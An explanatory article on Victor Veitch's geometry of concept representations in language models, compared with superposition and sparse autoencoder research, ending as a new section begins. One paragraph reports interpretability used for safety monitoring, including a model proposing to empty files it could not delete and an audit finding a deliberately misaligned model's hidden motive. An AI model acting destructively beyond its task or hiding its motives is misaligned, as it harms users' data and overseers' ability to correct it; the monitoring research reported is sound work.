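# Victor Veitch's work on concept geometry, superposition and sparse autoencoders

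## Two accounts of how language models represent concepts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands long. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The vectors that the network computes at each layer are called its activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the activations encode, for example whether some direction in that space indicates that a text is in French.

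Much of this research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents human-understandable concepts as directions in its internal vector space. Two lines of work have tried to make the idea precise. Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago, developed one of them with Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and others. Their account defines concepts through contrasts between words and derives what the concepts' directions must look like. They later extended it to categories and hierarchies of concepts. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, started by asking how a network could hold more concepts than it has dimensions, and then built a tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to search for those concepts.

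The mathematics is simplest at the very end of a language model. There the model has turned the whole preceding text x into a single context vector λ(x) with d entries. It also holds an unembedding vector γ(y), of the same length, for every token y in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

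The hypothesis is older than these models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues studied a simpler system with one vector per word and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". Such analogies worked less reliably than that example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. They also counted 612 papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 596 of them from 2024 and 2025. They found that the phrase covers claims of very different strength. The strong version, that models represent all features as directions, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, and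 most research relies on it.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated the hypothesis in the form that Anthropic's later work assumes. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and an activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x_i is how strongly feature i is present. But single neurons, the individual entries of an activation vector, often respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

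Superposition would explain such neurons. Only n directions can be exactly orthogonal in n dimensions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n, so a network can store many more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap slightly. When one feature is active, the others that overlap with it then appear faintly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two sparse features rarely occur together.

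To show that training can produce this arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a very small network. Its input x is a list of n artificial features, each equal to zero with probability S and otherwise drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix transposed tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a learned offset, and training minimises the squared error, with a higher weight on more important features. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than m features.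 The ReLU makes this possible because it removes negative interference. If only one feature is active, a feature pointing the opposite way gets a negative reading, which becomes zero. A slightly negative b also removes small positive readings.

In larger runs with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions settled into opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, much as repelling charges spread out over a sphere. The features in these runs were statistically independent, so the shapes result from packing and not from what the features mean. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model and said it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

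If real networks do store sparse features this way, one can try to run the process backwards. An SAE learns a large dictionary of vectors d_i and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them:

ĥ = b + Σ f_i(h) d_i, with f_i(h) = ReLU(e_i·h + c_i)

The encoder vector e_i and the offset c_i determine how active feature i is, and the decoder vector d_i is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

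‖h − ĥ‖² + s Σ f_i(h) ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, which drives most of the f_i to zero. The number s sets the balance between the two terms.

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and closely studied one with 4,096 features. They chose the SAE partly because it is a weak method, since a stronger one might recover features that the model's own simple layers cannot access. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which came from outside Anthropic, also used dictionary learning to address superposition at about the same time.

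In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from halfway through the model, taken from the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

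Anthropic still uses SAEs, though its researchers complain about the volume of output. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from June, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson call SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers look for the features that are active in a worrying transcript and can then monitor other transcripts for them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case where a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying files that it had trouble deleting. But an SAE processes one token at a time, so even a short transcript yields thousands of feature activations or more, many of them about syntax. Der and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation.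 A judging model preferred its features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% correct against 95%.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an alternative to SAEs that trains one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. Anthropic says it developed the method because trained researchers still have to interpret the output of SAEs and similar tools. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, an auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools available. The verbal explanations take a lot of compute to produce and are sometimes false, so Anthropic looks for independent confirmation before relying on them.

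### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) began *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* by observing that researchers were using "linear" in at least three senses. In the subspace sense, the vector differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man" and all similar pairs point the same way. In the measurement sense, a linear function of the context vector gives the log-odds that the next word will have a certain property. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector to the context vector changes one property of the output without changing the others.

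They define a concept causally, as something one can change in isolation, such as the language of a word or the sex of the person it names. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and sex are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but the changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not.

From there the softmax formula does most of the work. It implies that

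log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose that all such differences are positive multiples of one vector, γ̄_W, for the concept W. Then the dot product λ(x)·γ̄_W measures the concept in any context, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. Adding a steering vector λ̄_W to λ(x) shifts the log-odds for any other concept Z in proportion to λ̄_W·γ̄_Z, so steering leaves Z unchanged exactly when that product is zero. The vector that measures a concept and the vector that steers it are therefore in different spaces, and converting one to the other requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

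Training does not determine the angles between concept vectors. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, replacing every γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and every λ(x) by A^(−T)λ(x), where A^(−T) is the inverse of A transposed, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The dot products change only by an amount that is the same for all tokens, which cancels in the softmax. But the angles can change. In two dimensions, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) leaves the vector (1, 0) where it is and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so a right angle becomes 45 degrees. Two concepts can therefore be orthogonal in one model but not in another that makes identical predictions.

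Park and colleagues settle the matter by a requirement: causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. They call an inner product with this property a causal inner product. To estimate it they assume that, for a token picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept says next to nothing about a separable one; learning that a word is French does not help in guessing whether it refers to a man. The covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, Cov(γ), then fixes the inner product except for d free numbers. They have no principle for choosing these and set them all to one, which gives

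⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

This amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors (changing coordinates so that their covariance is the identity matrix) and then taking ordinary dot products. In the new coordinates, a concept's measuring and steering vectors are the same, which connects the intervention sense to the other two.

The test used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and 27 concepts: 22 grammatical and semantic relations from a standard analogy collection, four pairs of languages, and common versus rare words. For 26 of them, the difference within each word pair lined up with the average difference of the other pairs far better than differences between random words did. The exception was "thing to part", which showed no common direction. Most concepts were close to orthogonal to each other, but the verb forms clustered together, as did the language pairs.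 The concept vectors could also steer the model's output. After the opening "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

### What an angle means

In the toy model, the angle between two directions measures only interference. In the Chicago account, a right angle corresponds to concepts that can vary independently, and other angles can suggest that the concepts are related. Capitalisation, for example, was not orthogonal to the language pairs that involve English or German, perhaps because those languages capitalise differently from French and Spanish and from each other.

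Both groups noticed that one can multiply a word embedding by a matrix and undo the change in the next set of weights. Elhage and colleagues conclude from this symmetry that the coordinate axes have no special status. Park and colleagues go further and conclude that ordinary angles have none either, which affects SAEs directly.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the SAE uses an inner product through its loss function. The paper examines which changes of coordinates preserve each commonly used quantity (a group action is a family of such changes). An activation can still be written as a sum of features after any invertible linear change, provided the dictionary changes with it. But only rotations and reflections preserve the SAE's reconstruction error, because it uses ordinary Euclidean distance. An SAE trained on whitened activations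 would therefore be solving a different problem and might well learn a different dictionary. Cosines between ordinary SAE features also can't be compared with cosines under the causal inner product without conversion.

One could reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts. Yao and colleagues accept this but want evidence that the angles recur across training runs before anyone treats them as more than a feature of one run. They credit Park and colleagues with stating their inner product openly, but note the objection that whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality.

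### How many concepts fit

Because the Chicago account requires causally separable concepts to be exactly orthogonal, vectors with d entries can represent at most d concepts that are all causally separable from one another. For N such concepts, each steering vector has a positive dot product with its own measuring vector and a zero product with all the other measuring vectors, so the N × N table of products has rank N. Vectors with d entries cannot produce a table of rank higher than d. The limit does not apply to concepts in general, because inseparable ones need not be orthogonal. But a dictionary of 34 million features could fit the account only if most of its features were inseparable from many others, or if the orthogonality were approximate.

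In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how many dimensions the approximate version needs. They separate two claims that researchers tend to merge. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature vectors; linear accessibility means that a linear probe, a dot product with a fixed vector, can read each feature to within a small error. For m features with at most k active at once, a classical result shows that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and that nearly as many are necessary.

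Because the required number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition account. The requirement grows much faster with k, the number of features active at once. Nearly orthogonal random vectors show why k² is enough. If any two overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε, and halving the permitted overlap takes four times as many dimensions. With 300 active features, roughly the upper limit on the average for Claude 3 Sonnet, k² is 90,000. That figure is for the worst case, in which all the overlaps push a reading the same way. In ordinary text many would cancel, and a model could probably work with fewer dimensions. The gap between k and k² also supports Bricken and colleagues' worry that a search algorithm can be too strong,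 since a nonlinear decoder can recover features from a space too small for linear reading.

Their second result corrects the usual picture of superposition by showing that each feature's vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes. The feature vectors can point in almost the same direction, as long as the probes differ from them suitably. Vectors align with their own probes, and different features become nearly orthogonal, only when all the vectors and probes have length close to one. The two accounts are much closer here than their different terms suggest. Park and colleagues derived the same condition between vectors and probes from the softmax, λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0, except that they require the product to be zero rather than small.

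### Which layer, and whose concepts

The derivations of Park and colleagues rely on unembedding vectors, which apply only to the final layer's output. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. SAEs can be trained on any layer, and Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected abstract features there. Lee and colleagues support that choice with their finding that linear probes and steering tend to work best in middle layers, at the 15th of 28 in one broad comparison. They regard the mismatch between this finding and a theory of the last layer as an open problem. Part of the mismatch may arise because a probe shows that information is present at some layer, while the Chicago account concerns what changes the output.

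Being free to choose the layer can also create a problem for measuring angles. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, compares "query" and "key" vectors by dot product. Yao and colleagues observe that one can stretch or skew the keys without changing these dot products, as long as one undoes the change in the queries. Angles between keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model down. The same change does not affect the residual stream, so it is not an objection to measuring angles there.

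The accounts also differ in who picks the concepts. Park and colleagues started from word pairs that people had compiled, and used only words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2. They knew what each direction was supposed to mean and could check it against pairs left out of the estimate. But the method finds only concepts that someone thought to look for, and it has trouble with a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which, as Lee and colleagues note, has no natural counterpart to form a pair with. An SAE does not need a list of concepts in advance. Elhage and colleagues wanted to allow for features that people do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might learn. However, someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means, without known correct answers to check against. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a rough guide to the quality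 of a dictionary, and said they had little confidence that it was the best measure.

Despite these differences, both accounts treat concepts as vectors that add, and both distinguish reading a concept from writing it. The SAE's encoder vectors correspond to Park and colleagues' measuring vectors, and its decoder vectors correspond to their steering vectors. A model can also keep separable concepts nearly orthogonal while representing many more features than it has dimensions. However, only separable concepts are required to be orthogonal, and many concepts are not separable. For example, a mammal is always an animal, and neither the toy model nor the causal inner product alone determines how the vectors for those two concepts should be arranged.

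## What polytopes and hierarchy predict about autoencoder features

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the Chicago account to concepts that contain other concepts, as animal contains mammal. They showed where the vectors for such concepts must lie if a model represents them linearly. They also argued that SAEs search for vectors that are needlessly hard to tell apart.

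### From a direction to a vector

The new paper associates each concept with the set of tokens that have the property. The earlier paper's word pairs do not work for "is about an animal", because "dog" has no natural non-animal partner. One concept is subordinate to another if its tokens are a subset of the other's. For example, mammal is subordinate to animal, and so is the choice between "dog" and "cat".

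The earlier definition also did not fix the length of a steering vector, since any positive multiple of it steers the same concept. But "mammal minus animal" is not well defined until the lengths of both vectors are fixed.

To obtain lengths, Park and colleagues strengthen the definition: the animal vector must leave subordinate concepts unchanged, as well as causally separable ones. If adding it made mammals more likely relative to birds, it would represent a mixture of animal and mammal. Write u for the direction of animal, with length one, and g(y) for the whitened unembedding vector of token y. Adding u to the context vector changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by

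u·(g(cat) − g(dog))

The choice between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to animal, so this change must be zero, and the two tokens must have the same dot product with u. The argument works for any two animal tokens, and also for any two tokens that are not animals. Animal tokens therefore all share one value, and the other tokens all share a lower one. A suitable choice of origin for the unembedding space sets the lower value to zero. The result is the paper's Theorem 4:

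u·g(y) = b if y is an animal token, and 0 if it is not

The vector representation of animal points along u and has length b, so it equals the part of each animal token's vector that lies in that direction. This part is the same for "cat" and "dog" because they are equally animals. If there are as many linearly independent concept directions as the space has dimensions, the same reasoning fixes one origin for all of them.

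The theorem assumes that a perfect linear representation exists. Real models can meet this condition only approximately, partly because tokens such as "crane" have several meanings.

### Categories as polytopes

A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, has one vector for each value. Park and colleagues represent the category by the convex hull of these vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains their endpoints. With four values, this shape is normally a tetrahedron.

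Under this definition, even unrelated words such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running" form a triangle. For natural categories, the paper also requires that each set of probabilities over the values have a context vector that produces it. If the vectors for three values lay on one line, no movement along it could make one value more likely without also shifting the odds between the other two. In a triangle, moving towards one corner, perpendicular to the opposite side, makes that corner's value more likely without shifting those odds. By induction, the vectors for k values must form a simplex, a shape whose k corners span k − 1 dimensions.

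In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any four vectors form a tetrahedron, so finding one is little evidence for the theory. A stricter test is the theory's prediction that, in the subspace spanned by the differences between the corners, all mammal tokens will fall on one point, all bird tokens on another, and all tokens outside the category on zero.

### Why hierarchy produces right angles

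Theorem 8 concerns the difference between a child's vector and its parent's. The vector mammal − animal represents the contrast between mammals and other animals, which is subordinate to animal. Because steering and measuring vectors coincide after whitening, adding the animal vector changes the odds of a mammal against another animal in proportion to the dot product of animal and mammal − animal. The strengthened definition allows no such change, so

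animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The same equation holds for bird, and subtracting one equation from the other gives animal · (bird − mammal) = 0, so moving from mammal to bird doesn't change the amount of "animal". The theorem also implies that animal − plant is orthogonal to bird − mammal, and that each step down the hierarchy is orthogonal to the step before. For example, the step from organism to animal is orthogonal to the step from animal to mammal.

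A child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular vector. By Pythagoras, ‖mammal‖² = ‖animal‖² + ‖mammal − animal‖², so more specific concepts have longer vectors.

### The polytopes of the toy model

Elhage and colleagues also found triangles and tetrahedra, but each corner of those shapes is an independent feature. Three such features form a triangle because they share two dimensions, which leaves each with two-thirds of a dimension. The corners of Park and colleagues' triangle are mutually exclusive values of one category, and the triangle does not depend on a shortage of dimensions.

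The triangles also sit in different places. The toy model's triangle is centred on the origin, and each pair of its vectors has a cosine of −0.5. The three vectors sum to zero, so the activation is the same when all three features are equally active as when none is, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. The triangle for mammal, bird and fish lies away from the origin because all three vectors contain the animal vector, and its corners span three dimensions instead of two.

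Park and colleagues' work does not explain the polytopes that the toy model produced from independent features, although they remark that it can be seen as partly explaining them. Features that vary freely are causally separable, so they should be orthogonal under the Chicago account, but the toy model puts them 120 degrees apart when it has too few dimensions. The toy model also produces pentagons, in which five features share two dimensions, whereas five values of a natural category need four dimensions. Both theorems also depend on a softmax, which the toy model does not have.

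The remark fits another of Elhage and colleagues' experiments better. They allowed only one feature from a set to be active at a time, as with the values of a category. The network tended to give these features opposing directions. Subtracting the animal vector from the vectors for mammal, bird and fish can leave a similar arrangement around the origin. But the shapes in toy networks depend heavily on how the network is trained. Shi and colleagues report that a different loss function or correlated data replaces the small polytopes with large blocks, clusters or rings.

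Simplices also appear in classification networks. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on "neural collapse", in which a network's categories converge on the corners of a simplex in its final layer. Later studies treated next-token prediction as classification and found a similar structure. That setting is closer to Park and colleagues' than the toy model is.

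### What SAE features should look like

Park and colleagues argue that an SAE may have trouble separating features for animal, mammal and bird, because their vectors are "strongly co-linear", meaning that they point in similar directions. They recommend looking instead for animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal, which separate cleanly and are as easy to interpret. They did not train an SAE to check this, but Veitch and others later built one that includes a hierarchy, in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025).

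The argument predicts that if an SAE learns flat features, one for each whole concept, the vectors for siblings such as mammal and bird should share a component that matches their parent's vector. The differences between siblings should be orthogonal to the parent's vector. Finding that the differences between k siblings lie in a subspace of k − 1 dimensions would not support the argument, because this is true of any k vectors. If the SAE learns the differences themselves as features, each should be active only when the parent is, since every mammal is an animal.

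However, Theorem 8 does not guarantee that siblings overlap. Their dot product is

mammal · bird = ‖animal‖² + (mammal − animal)·(bird − animal)

and the last term can be negative. With animal = (1, 0), mammal = (1, 1) and bird = (1, −1), the theorem holds and yet mammal and bird are orthogonal. Strong collinearity requires the siblings' own steps to be short, or at least not to point in opposing directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a similar pattern as "conditional orthogonality": features at different levels of a hierarchy should interfere little, while those at the same level may overlap. Standard SAEs push all their features towards near-orthogonality, whatever their place in a hierarchy.

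The theorems, like the earlier results, concern whitened vectors at the final layer, so applying them to most SAEs is an extrapolation. The restriction to single-token names also remains, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it excludes cases such as the relation between Babe Ruth and baseball players.

### A worked example

A small example shows how a sparsity penalty treats the two kinds of dictionary. Let animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 1), and suppose a text about a mammal produces exactly the mammal vector as its activation. Mammal and bird each have length √5, or about 2.24, and their dot product is 4, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. The vectors animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal are (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All three are orthogonal here, although the theorem does not require the last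 two to be orthogonal to each other.

Now scale every dictionary vector to length one and rebuild the activations exactly. The L1 penalty is the sum of the feature activities.

| | Flat dictionary | Hierarchical dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors, before scaling | animal, mammal, bird | animal, mammal − animal, bird − animal |
| Text about a mammal | 1 active feature, L1 = 2.24 | 2 active features, L1 = 3 |
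| Text about an unspecified animal | 1 active feature, L1 = 2 | 1 active feature, L1 = 2 |

The flat dictionary never has a higher penalty than the hierarchical one, and its penalty is lower for mammals and birds. This holds for any choice of numbers. The flat dictionary represents mammal with a single vector, while the hierarchical one adds the animal vector and a second vector in a different direction, and the combined length of those two is always greater.

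If every animal in the training text is a mammal or a bird, the flat dictionary can drop its animal vector, because the mammal and bird vectors rebuild everything. This is feature splitting, where narrow features replace a general one. If some texts mention an animal without saying which kind, the dictionary still needs an animal feature, but the sparsest solution keeps it inactive for mammals and birds. This is called absorption. Someone who looked only at the texts where the feature was active would label it "animal" and would not notice that it missed most animals. An encoder with no offset can easily produce this pattern. The encoder vector (1, −2, −2) gives the animal feature an activity of 2 on (2, 0, 0) and of 0 on both (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1).

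This is only an illustration. A real SAE divides its dictionary among many concepts, allows some reconstruction error and may not find the optimal solution. The penalty also doesn't account for the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary can't hold a vector for every kind of animal, so general features are more useful in it.

### Splitting and absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and showed it in language models using spelling, where the right answers are known. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, one feature appeared to mean "starts with S". It did not activate on the token "short", but a feature specific to that word did. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but the feature was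 about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" component.

They also built a toy version with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE's feature for the parent did not activate when the child was present, and the child's dictionary vector became the sum of the parent and child vectors.

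A short proof shows why. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's own contribution, orthogonal to each other and of length one, so that the activation is f₁ alone or f₁ + f₂. Take the dictionary vectors f₁ and f₂ + δf₁, with encoder vectors f₁ − δf₂ and f₂, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If the parent appears alone with probability p₁₀ and with the child with probability p₁₁, the expected L1 penalty is

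p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ grows. Shi and colleagues caution that this covers a single family of solutions and does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. They also note that it lets the dictionary vectors grow longer, which makes activity look cheaper. That last gap is easy to close. With vectors of length one, the cost when both are present is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

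In Park and colleagues' terms, f₁ is animal and f₂ is mammal − animal. Chanin and colleagues assume that these are orthogonal, and Theorem 8 gives a reason why they might be. At full absorption, the child's dictionary vector is f₁ + f₂, which is the correct vector for mammal. The error is that the animal feature does not activate alongside it. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty even if f₁ and f₂ are not orthogonal, because the length of f₁ + f₂ is less than the sum of their lengths whenever they are not parallel, so finding absorption in a trained SAE is no evidence for Theorem 8.

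Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 0.35 in the main set of SAEs. They also point out that the measure relies on three hand-set thresholds, has no estimate of false positives and covers only first letters. The measure also misses partial absorption, in which the parent's feature stays weakly active instead of turning off. This often happened in the toy model when the parent varied in strength. Partial absorption appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so it does not require a strict hierarchy. A spelling test does not show how often absorption affects categories of meaning, such as kinds of animal.

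Splitting is even weaker evidence of a hierarchy. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others with data from just two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed vectors had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two vectors. A wider SAE may therefore split a feature even where the model has no finer concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes another problem, composition, in which one feature stands for a combination of independent concepts because one active feature is penalized less than several.

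Later work has tried to say when the penalty wins. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as degrees of one phenomenon, the spread of a single concept over several dictionary vectors. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for something different: the children's features disappear into one shared direction, so that a fruit feature replaces those for apple, banana and pear. If k children are active at once, each with an individual part of size α, and every active feature costs λ, the shared direction alone is cheaper than separate child features once

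λ > α²k/(k − 1)

Using only the shared direction reduces the number of active features by k − 1 but loses the individual parts. When only one child is active at a time, as in the worked example, the reduction is zero and the threshold becomes infinite. A sparsity penalty can thus remove the parent's activity when its children appear one at a time, or remove the children when they appear in groups and differ little.

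### Does superposition explain the arrangement?

In all these examples, a feature's position reflects its meaning. Superposition alone doesn't explain this, because any set of nearly orthogonal directions would do. Some interpretability researchers argue that superposition leaves out an important part of what SAEs find. With a perfect description of every feature and when it is active, someone could build a copy of the activation space with the features in random, nearly orthogonal positions. The description would fit the copy too, but the copy would lack structure that a model may well use. In real models, the days of the week lie on a circle in order, related SAE features form clusters, and features that split from the same general feature stay close together.

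This is a good objection to the toy model with independent features, but superposition does not require independence. Elhage and colleagues found that their network tended to make correlated features orthogonal and, when it lacked the room, placed them side by side. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains why closeness can help. If two features tend to occur together, the overlap between them is partly useful information, because one being active makes the other more likely. The autoencoders in that study grouped related features and arranged the months in a cycle. Superposition combined with correlations in the data can therefore produce much of the structure cited in the objection.

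A complete table of correlations, however, is almost as complicated as the arrangement itself. Park and colleagues offer a much shorter rule, in which a child concept's vector is its parent's plus a perpendicular vector, but it covers only hierarchies and so does not explain why the days of the week form a circle. If a model can assign any probabilities to the seven days, their vectors must form a simplex with six dimensions, while a circle has only two. The circle could be a two-dimensional projection of the simplex, but the theorems don't explain why Tuesday would be next to Wednesday.

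## Does the predicted geometry reflect meaning?

Park and colleagues tested their theorems on Gemma-2B, an open model from Google with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, each represented by a vector of 2,048 entries. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each group to more general ones, such as "dog" to "mammal". A category's tokens are all the words at or below it in this hierarchy, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

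### The WordNet tests

Under Theorem 4, all of a category's words have the same dot product with its vector. Park and colleagues therefore estimated the vectors with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction that separates groups while keeping each group tight. If g_w is the whitened vector of a random word in the category, the direction is

Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w)

and the vector's length is the average projection of the words onto that direction. Fifty words are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so they used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. A plain average of the word vectors also worked, but left the words more scattered.

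They fitted each vector on 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else. For most categories, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words and refitted, the held-out words scored about 0. Words in a real category therefore share a component that is also present in words left out of the fit. Results were similar for verbs and for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

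Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding a unit vector for the contrast between two categories. This addition should change the odds between the categories without affecting contrasts within either one. The table gives the changes in log-odds.

| Vector added | Shift in that contrast | Contrast inside the second category | Shift in the inner contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
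| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A shift of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The ± figures are standard deviations over pairs of words, so they measure how much individual pairs vary, not how uncertain the average is. For a mammal-reptile pair one standard deviation from the average, the odds change by more than a factor of three. The exact theory requires no change for any such pair, but the changes cancel only on average.

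Whitening provides a baseline for that spread because it gives the vocabulary a variance of one in every direction. Adding an arbitrary vector of length one would therefore shift the log-odds between two random tokens by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). The inner contrasts shifted by about as much, so the small averages in the last column are a weak test. The large shifts in the second column are more informative, but the vectors that produced them were fitted on all the words, with none held out. The calculation also uses no actual text, because the change in log-odds depends only on the unembedding vectors and is the same in every context.

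### Nonsense categories

The first version of the paper had fewer controls, and some interpretability researchers objected that its plots were no evidence that the geometry reflected meaning. They ran the paper's code on categories of random, unrelated objects and found the same right angles and tetrahedra. They found them again with random unembedding vectors from an untrained model. They also expected joy words to fall on the negative side of the sadness axis, since joy and sadness are opposites, but the words clustered around zero.

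They argued that whitening and high dimension produce these patterns with almost any categories. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.022 for Gemma-2B. Whitening guarantees something similar whatever the model has learned. Over random pairs of whitened token vectors, the average squared dot product is exactly n, and so is the average squared length. If the lengths are similar, a typical cosine is therefore about √n/n, or 1/√n.

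The critics illustrated the point with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can then make all six vectors orthogonal, and we can give each of them length one. Invent a parent category containing a, b and c, and a child category containing only a. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then

parent · child = 1/3

parent · parent = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3

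parent · (child − parent) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

This is the hierarchical orthogonality of Theorem 8, for a hierarchy with no meaning. It depends on taking the parent as the average of a, b and c. The critics instead wrote the parent as the sum a + b + c, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 rather than the zero that orthogonality requires. Their argument still holds, because Park and colleagues' estimator behaves much more like an average than a sum.

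### Park's reply and the new controls

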